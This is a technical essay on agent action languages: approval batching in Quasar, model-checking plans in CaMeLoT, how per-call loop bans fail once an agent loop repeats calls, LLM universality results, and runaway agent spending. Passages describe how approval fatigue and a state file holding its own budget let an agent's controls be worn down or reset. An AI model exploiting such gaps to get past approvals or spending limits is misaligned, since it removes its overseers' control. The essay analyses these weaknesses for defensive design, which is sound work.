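Many coding agents ask the user before each risky action. People soon get tired of these questions and approve everything. *Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of interruptions by separating a program's internal code, which handles calculations and conditional logic, from its external calls, which use tools that can affect the outside world. Only the external calls need approval. The model writes a restricted form of Python, which a compiler translates into the Quasar language.

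An ordinary Python program has to stop for the user's approval at every external call, so the earlier program that queries sales in five regions would interrupt the user five times. Quasar first runs as much internal code as it can, then collects all the external calls whose arguments are already available and submits them to the user for approval as one batch. The five regions are in the program from the start, so the user would get one request that lists five queries. A call that needs the result of an earlier one goes into a later batch. If the user rejects a batch, the program ends.

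Quasar required approval 26 percent less often on average than Python on AgentDojo and a set of questions about images. It required approval 97 percent less often on a research benchmark with about 100 documents per question. Quasar also runs independent calls at the same time, which cut running time by 27 percent on AgentDojo and 93 percent on the research benchmark. Its accuracy on AgentDojo was 63.4 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for unrestricted Python.

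Batching calls reduces interruptions, but not necessarily the amount to review. A batch of 100 calls takes as long to read carefully as 100 separate requests, and a tired user may approve it just as quickly.

Quasar's guarantee that no external call happens without approval comes from its permissions, and would hold however much the internal code could compute. The limits on the internal code are still useful because they ensure that it always stops. Its only loop goes through a finished list. Quasar waits until the internal code can go no further before it asks the user for approval, so an endless internal loop would postpone the question forever. If the language were more powerful, Quasar would need to limit the number of internal steps.

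Quasar can also handle uncertain answers. If a model can't tell whether an image shows an alcoholic drink, Quasar can follow both branches of the next `if` and keep every possible result. With an unbounded `while` loop, continuing might always remain possible, and the calculation would then never end.

### When simpler control flow helps

Defenders of the ban can fairly reply that permissions are easier to analyse in simple programs. If the loop that sends a secret on its third repetition only ever ran twice, for example, the secret would never leave, but the tool that marks variables would still report a leak. In a language where the program has to state the number of repetitions, the tool could write out the loop's body twice and see that the program is safe. Writing out the body gets impractical for long loops, and the tool still needs a cruder method for loops over lists of unknown length.

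Nikolaou and colleagues take advantage of CaMeL's simple plans. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns a plan into a diagram with a state for each step and arrows to the possible next steps. A program called a model checker then examines every path before the plan runs. One rule for a security team is that an agent must confirm which computer is affected before it disconnects that computer from the network:

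A[¬isolate U confirm]

This means that on all paths (A), no isolation happens until (U) there has been a confirmation. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the model, which can repair the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this way. The other six depended on facts that nobody knows before the plan runs, such as who can read a file. The researchers also wrote seven unsafe plans for the security team, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of these rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the comparison mainly shows that rules about the order of actions need a different kind of check.

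CaMeLoT's diagrams treat a loop as a choice between repeating and leaving. They could represent an unbounded `while` loop in the same way, and rules about what must never happen would still be safe to check. Rules about what must eventually happen are harder to check with unbounded loops. Suppose a plan opens an incident ticket, goes through a list of computers and then closes the ticket. A checker can assume that a loop over a finite list ends, so it can confirm that the plan closes the ticket if the tools respond. With a `while` loop, the checker would first need a proof that the loop ends.

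Programs are also harder to analyze if they can store functions in variables and pass them around, because a tool often can't tell from a line of code which function it will call, or what that function might do with a secret. Odersky and colleagues note that precise analysis of such programs can take time that grows exponentially with their length. Tallam and Miller would avoid the problem by writing CaMeL's plans in a simpler language with bounded loops and no functions that take other functions as arguments.

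A ban on Turing completeness wouldn't require a ban on passing functions as arguments, since total languages such as Dhall allow it. TACIT allows both that and recursion. A function's type in TACIT lists the capabilities it can use, so the compiler doesn't need to search the whole program to find out what an unknown function might do.

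## How unrestricted computation returns

A designer can remove every unbounded loop from an agent's action language and still have a Turing-complete system. For example, in a bounded-loop language, a program that checks for a deployment notice in Slack must stop after a fixed number of checks, such as twenty. If the notice hasn't arrived by then, the model can call the program again and the agent loop will run it for another twenty checks, so the agent can wait as long as it could with an unbounded loop.

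### A counter machine in an agent loop

A counter machine is one of the simplest devices that can compute everything a Turing machine can. It has a few counters, which hold whole numbers of any size, and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1 from it, then sends the machine to another line. If an instruction would subtract from a counter that is already zero, the machine leaves the counter unchanged and goes to a different line instead.

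This program has no loops and no recursion. It performs a single step of a machine with two counters and three lines:

```python
line, a, b = load("state")

if line == 1 and a > 0:
    line, a = 2, a - 1
elif line == 2 and a > 0:
    line, a = 3, a - 1
elif line == 3:
    line, b = 1, b + 1
else:
    line = 0

save("state", line, a, b)
```

The functions `load` and `save` read and write a small file. The agent loop runs the program repeatedly until the line number is 0. Starting from line 1 with `a` = 5 and `b` = 0, the machine subtracts 2 from `a` for every 1 it adds to `b`. After eight calls it stops with `b` = 2, which is half of 5, rounded down.

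Halving is most of what a Turing machine needs. Kladov's translation into LOOP stores the tape as two numbers, one for each side of the head, and moves the head by halving one number and doubling the other. A counter machine can do both if it has a third counter for scratch work. The line on which the halving ends shows whether the number was even or odd, and so which symbol was on the tape. With more `elif` branches, the same kind of program can therefore perform the steps of any Turing machine, including a universal one. (Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that even two counters are enough if the input is suitably encoded.)

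The program for a universal machine is fixed, and the numbers in the file at the start determine what it computes. Any single call is trivial to analyse because it makes a limited number of comparisons, changes at most one counter and stops. But no checker can always tell whether the series of calls will end, since that is the halting problem. Limiting each call to a thousand steps would make no difference, because no call comes near that limit.

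This assumes the numbers in the file can grow without limit. With two 64-bit counters and no other storage, the system would have only finitely many states. But it could still run longer than anyone would wait, so in practice the number of calls matters more.

### Language models with memory

A language model can replace the step program. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated this with Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. A deterministic model that reads a text of limited length can receive only finitely many texts, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton, as *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) also proves. Schuurmans added an external memory and an outer loop. The loop fetches a prompt from memory, inserts the symbol under the head of a simulated tape, sends the prompt to the model and stores the values specified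 in the model's answer. The loop ends when the next prompt is the word "halt".

Schuurmans chose a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, so the model would receive only 29 different prompts. He tried all 29, and the model answered each correctly. The result assumes unlimited memory and an outer loop that nobody interrupts. It was also fragile, since some other models failed and he couldn't get reliable answers to prompts containing "if … then … else".

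One could object that the code around the model did too much of the computation in the earlier result. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini accept this criticism in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) and use a much simpler arrangement. The model reads the first two symbols of a long string, its answer is added to the end of the string, and the first symbol is deleted. With the right 2,027 rules, this procedure can simulate a universal Turing machine. They wrote a prompt containing the rules and confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly.

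Sixteen of those rules add two symbols instead of one. Without them the string could not grow, and the system would have only as much memory as its input takes up. Universality here comes from repetition and a growing string, and has little to do with intelligence, since a table with 2,027 rows could replace Gemini here. The method is also impractical. If the string has 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one square to the right takes 980,400 calls to the model.

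Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many earlier claims about Turing-complete language models are misleading, because the proofs use a longer context or more precise arithmetic for longer inputs. In effect, they use a different model for each length of input. For one fixed model, the computing power depends on what the surrounding software keeps between calls:

| What the software keeps | What the whole system can compute |
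|---|---|
| A short summary that replaces earlier text | Only what a machine with fixed memory can |
| A string that moves along but never grows | What a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| A memory that the model can read and write without limit | Everything a Turing machine can |

A system of the first kind can't even check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical. But a coding agent that summarises its conversation can usually also write files, which puts it in the last row. *Neural Paging* (2026) states the conditions for such a result: the external memory must grow with the input, and the agent must be able to retrieve what it stored.

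Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single model with fixed numerical precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. But they also prove that for any Turing machine, they can construct two models that simulate it using a memory and a few simple tools. As in the counter example, each cycle performs one step of the machine.

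They also tested existing models on 1,300 arithmetic problems. On problems with 30 operations, an agent that did one operation at a time scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the same model answering in one go. On short problems the agent sometimes did no better, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the agent loop, even if they restrict the language inside it.

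### Agents that keep spending

People usually notice a missing limit when they get the bill. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive whose agent ran up about $1,000 in charges over one weekend, which he said was "not that much" but "pretty annoying". An agent can do this without being stuck in a loop if it keeps finding more work.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat model calls or other costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and they confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code. Of those 68, 65 could run up unlimited charges for model calls. The confirmed loops did not necessarily run forever in practice, and the tool can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons invisible in its code.

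One of them was in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again. It doesn't count the attempts, so it would keep trying for as long as the answers were empty. Each request would cost more than the last because the conversation gets longer.

Most popular agent frameworks already let developers limit the number of turns, but developers can leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place. Suppose a writing agent may take at most 20 turns, and a second agent grades its work and sends it back until the result is good enough. Each run stays within the limit, but nothing limits the number of runs. Hou and colleagues count a loop like this as unbounded unless a limit covers the grading as well as the writing.

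### Turing completeness by accident

Sometimes nobody meant to build a programming language at all, or a designer added one convenient feature too many. The database language SQL originally had no way to follow a chain of unknown length, such as an employee's manager, that manager's manager and so on. The SQL:1999 standard added recursive queries for this purpose. They can also run the halving machine:

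```sql
WITH RECURSIVE run(line, a, b) AS (
  SELECT 1, 5, 0
  UNION ALL
  SELECT CASE WHEN line = 1 AND a > 0 THEN 2
              WHEN line = 2 AND a > 0 THEN 3
              WHEN line = 3 THEN 1
              ELSE 0 END,
         CASE WHEN line < 3 AND a > 0 THEN a - 1 ELSE a END,
         CASE WHEN line = 3 THEN b + 1 ELSE b END
  FROM run WHERE line > 0
)
SELECT b FROM run WHERE line = 0;
```

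The first `SELECT` gives the starting state. The second calculates the next state from the latest one, and the database repeats this step until it produces no new row. The answer is again 2. A longer query of the same form can simulate any Turing machine if the numbers can be of any size. An agent with read-only access to a database can therefore start a query that never ends, so administrators need a time limit for queries.

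Gwern Branwen's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, the catalogue behind the Hacker News discussion mentioned earlier, collects cases like this. They include PowerPoint animations, the card game Magic: The Gathering, and the project-management tool Jira, in which somebody built a counter machine. The PowerPoint machine needs a person to keep clicking the only thing that can be clicked, so the person does the job of the agent loop. Web style sheets used to need clicks too, but according to Branwen, they apparently no longer do in recent versions of Chrome.

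Branwen's warning signs of Turing completeness include text substitution, templates and any rule that changes a cell according to its neighbours. Configuration formats often have text substitution and templates. This weakens one of the better arguments for the ban, that reviewers can easily see whether a new feature breaks it. They can spot a `while` loop, but few would have suspected that PowerPoint's animations are Turing-complete.

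Branwen considers accidental computing power dangerous because an attacker who can run a program inside the target can work out what to do next instead of guessing. For example, the FORCEDENTRY attack, which researchers discovered in 2021, installed spyware on iPhones through a file that used JBIG2, a compression format for scanned pages. JBIG2 lets a file combine pieces of images with logical operations, and the attackers built a small virtual computer out of those operations. But they also needed a memory bug in the software that read the file. Without such a bug, a JBIG2 file is a finite list of image operations, so the format would have passed a ban on Turing completeness. Fixing the bug, or isolating the image reader from the rest of the phone, would have protected people better than a weaker format.

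### Pressure from users

Designers also lift the restriction on purpose. In *Turing Incomplete Languages*, Neil Mitchell (2020) describes three languages he worked on that had the same history. The designers banned recursion and unbounded loops and announced that all programs terminate, which non-technical people took to mean that programs terminate quickly. Programmers then found that simple tasks had become "brain teasers", so the designers added recursion, and Mitchell writes that everything got better.

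Mitchell had to write sorting programs, parsers and tree searches in languages that are not Turing complete. Programmers can replace recursion with a list of work still to do. To replace an unbounded loop, they may have to build a huge list by repeated doubling and loop over it, so quicksort's worst case takes up memory as well as time. The resulting program is harder to read and needs far more memory, although it was supposed to be simpler and more predictable.

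This is one engineer's experience, and he names only one of the languages he has in mind. He also exempts languages like Idris and Hume, where the restrictions support proofs or resource analysis. Cedar and CEL belong with these exceptions, and both have kept their restrictions. Some designers have moved toward restriction instead. C++'s template system turned out to be Turing-complete, so a program could make the compiler run forever. Haskell requires similar calculations to pass a termination check by default, though programmers can switch the check off.

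The company Digital Asset designed Daml, the language Mitchell names, for contracts between financial institutions. In 2016 the company wrote that Daml was deliberately not Turing-complete, and said of Turing-complete languages that "what they gain in flexibility they lose in analysability". By 2020 it was telling programmers in Daml's manual to use recursion and explaining how to reverse a list with it. The change confused at least one user, Aelpheris, who had read the old announcement and asked on Daml's forum, in *Is Daml Turing Complete?*, whether it still applied. The answer was that it had been true at the time, but current versions are Turing-complete.

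A Digital Asset employee replied to Mitchell that the company hadn't left recursion out of Daml to make programs terminate. Until 2018, Daml came with a tool that checked in advance that no contract would fail for lack of somebody's authorisation. That guarantee is much more valuable than termination, and a better reason to restrict a language. But Mitchell answered that recursion had never been a problem for this tool. It ignored most of the data and checked only which statements a program could reach, and calling a function again doesn't reach any new statements. He added that the marketing department had nevertheless been keen on termination. So Daml's users had put up with a restriction that even the tool, its best justification, didn't require.

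The same discussion turned to eBPF, which had recently begun to allow bounded loops. One reader thought Linux would probably never allow unbounded ones. Mitchell predicted that the kernel's developers would find a limit on the number of instructions too crude, because a thousand slow memory operations can take too long, while a program may need more than a hundred thousand additions. He expected them to start enforcing some limits while programs run.

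Linux has since moved in this direction. In 2022 it gained a function that repeats code up to about eight million times without the verifier simulating every repetition, and in 2024 it gained an instruction that lets a loop continue until a counter in the kernel runs out. Both men's predictions have held up so far. eBPF still has no unlimited loops, but it relies more on metering and less on proving a limit in advance.

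Users can also do their computing outside the restricted language. *Config languages (and Dhall)*, a Dhall user's complaint about its limits, recommends that tools read plain JSON and let people generate it in any language they like. This is sensible because a generator that runs forever wastes time on its user's own computer, and the tool that reads the finished file still receives only data.

### Limits on the total

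Restrictions on each call remain useful, but only some carry over to a long series of calls. If no call can contact any server except api.example.com, no series of calls can either. The same applies to anything that no single call can change, such as a payroll file that the agent has no permission to write to.

Quantities, however, add up across calls. If each call costs at most five cents, 100,000 calls can cost $5,000. Small leaks also accumulate, as with CaMeL's retries. A program that sends each customer at most one email per run can send a second one the next time it runs, unless it or the mail system keeps a record.

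A limit on the total therefore has to cover every loop that can start the work again. For the agents that write and grade, adding a limit of ten rounds to the limit of 20 turns per round would hold the writer to 200 turns. But some loops don't appear in any one program. An agent might schedule a task for tomorrow, or send an email that starts another agent, which replies and starts the first one again. It is safest to limit spending at a point every run has to pass through, such as the account that pays for model calls. The agent also mustn't be able to change the count. If the counter machine's budget were in the same file as its state, the program could reset it.

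A daily spending limit suits agents that are meant to run indefinitely better than a lifetime limit, which would eventually stop them for no good reason. With a limit of $20 a day, the executive's agent could have spent only about $40 over the weekend, and on Monday he could have decided whether the work was worth more. The daily limit would have worked equally well if the agent wrote its programs in Python, as long as each program also had its own time limit.
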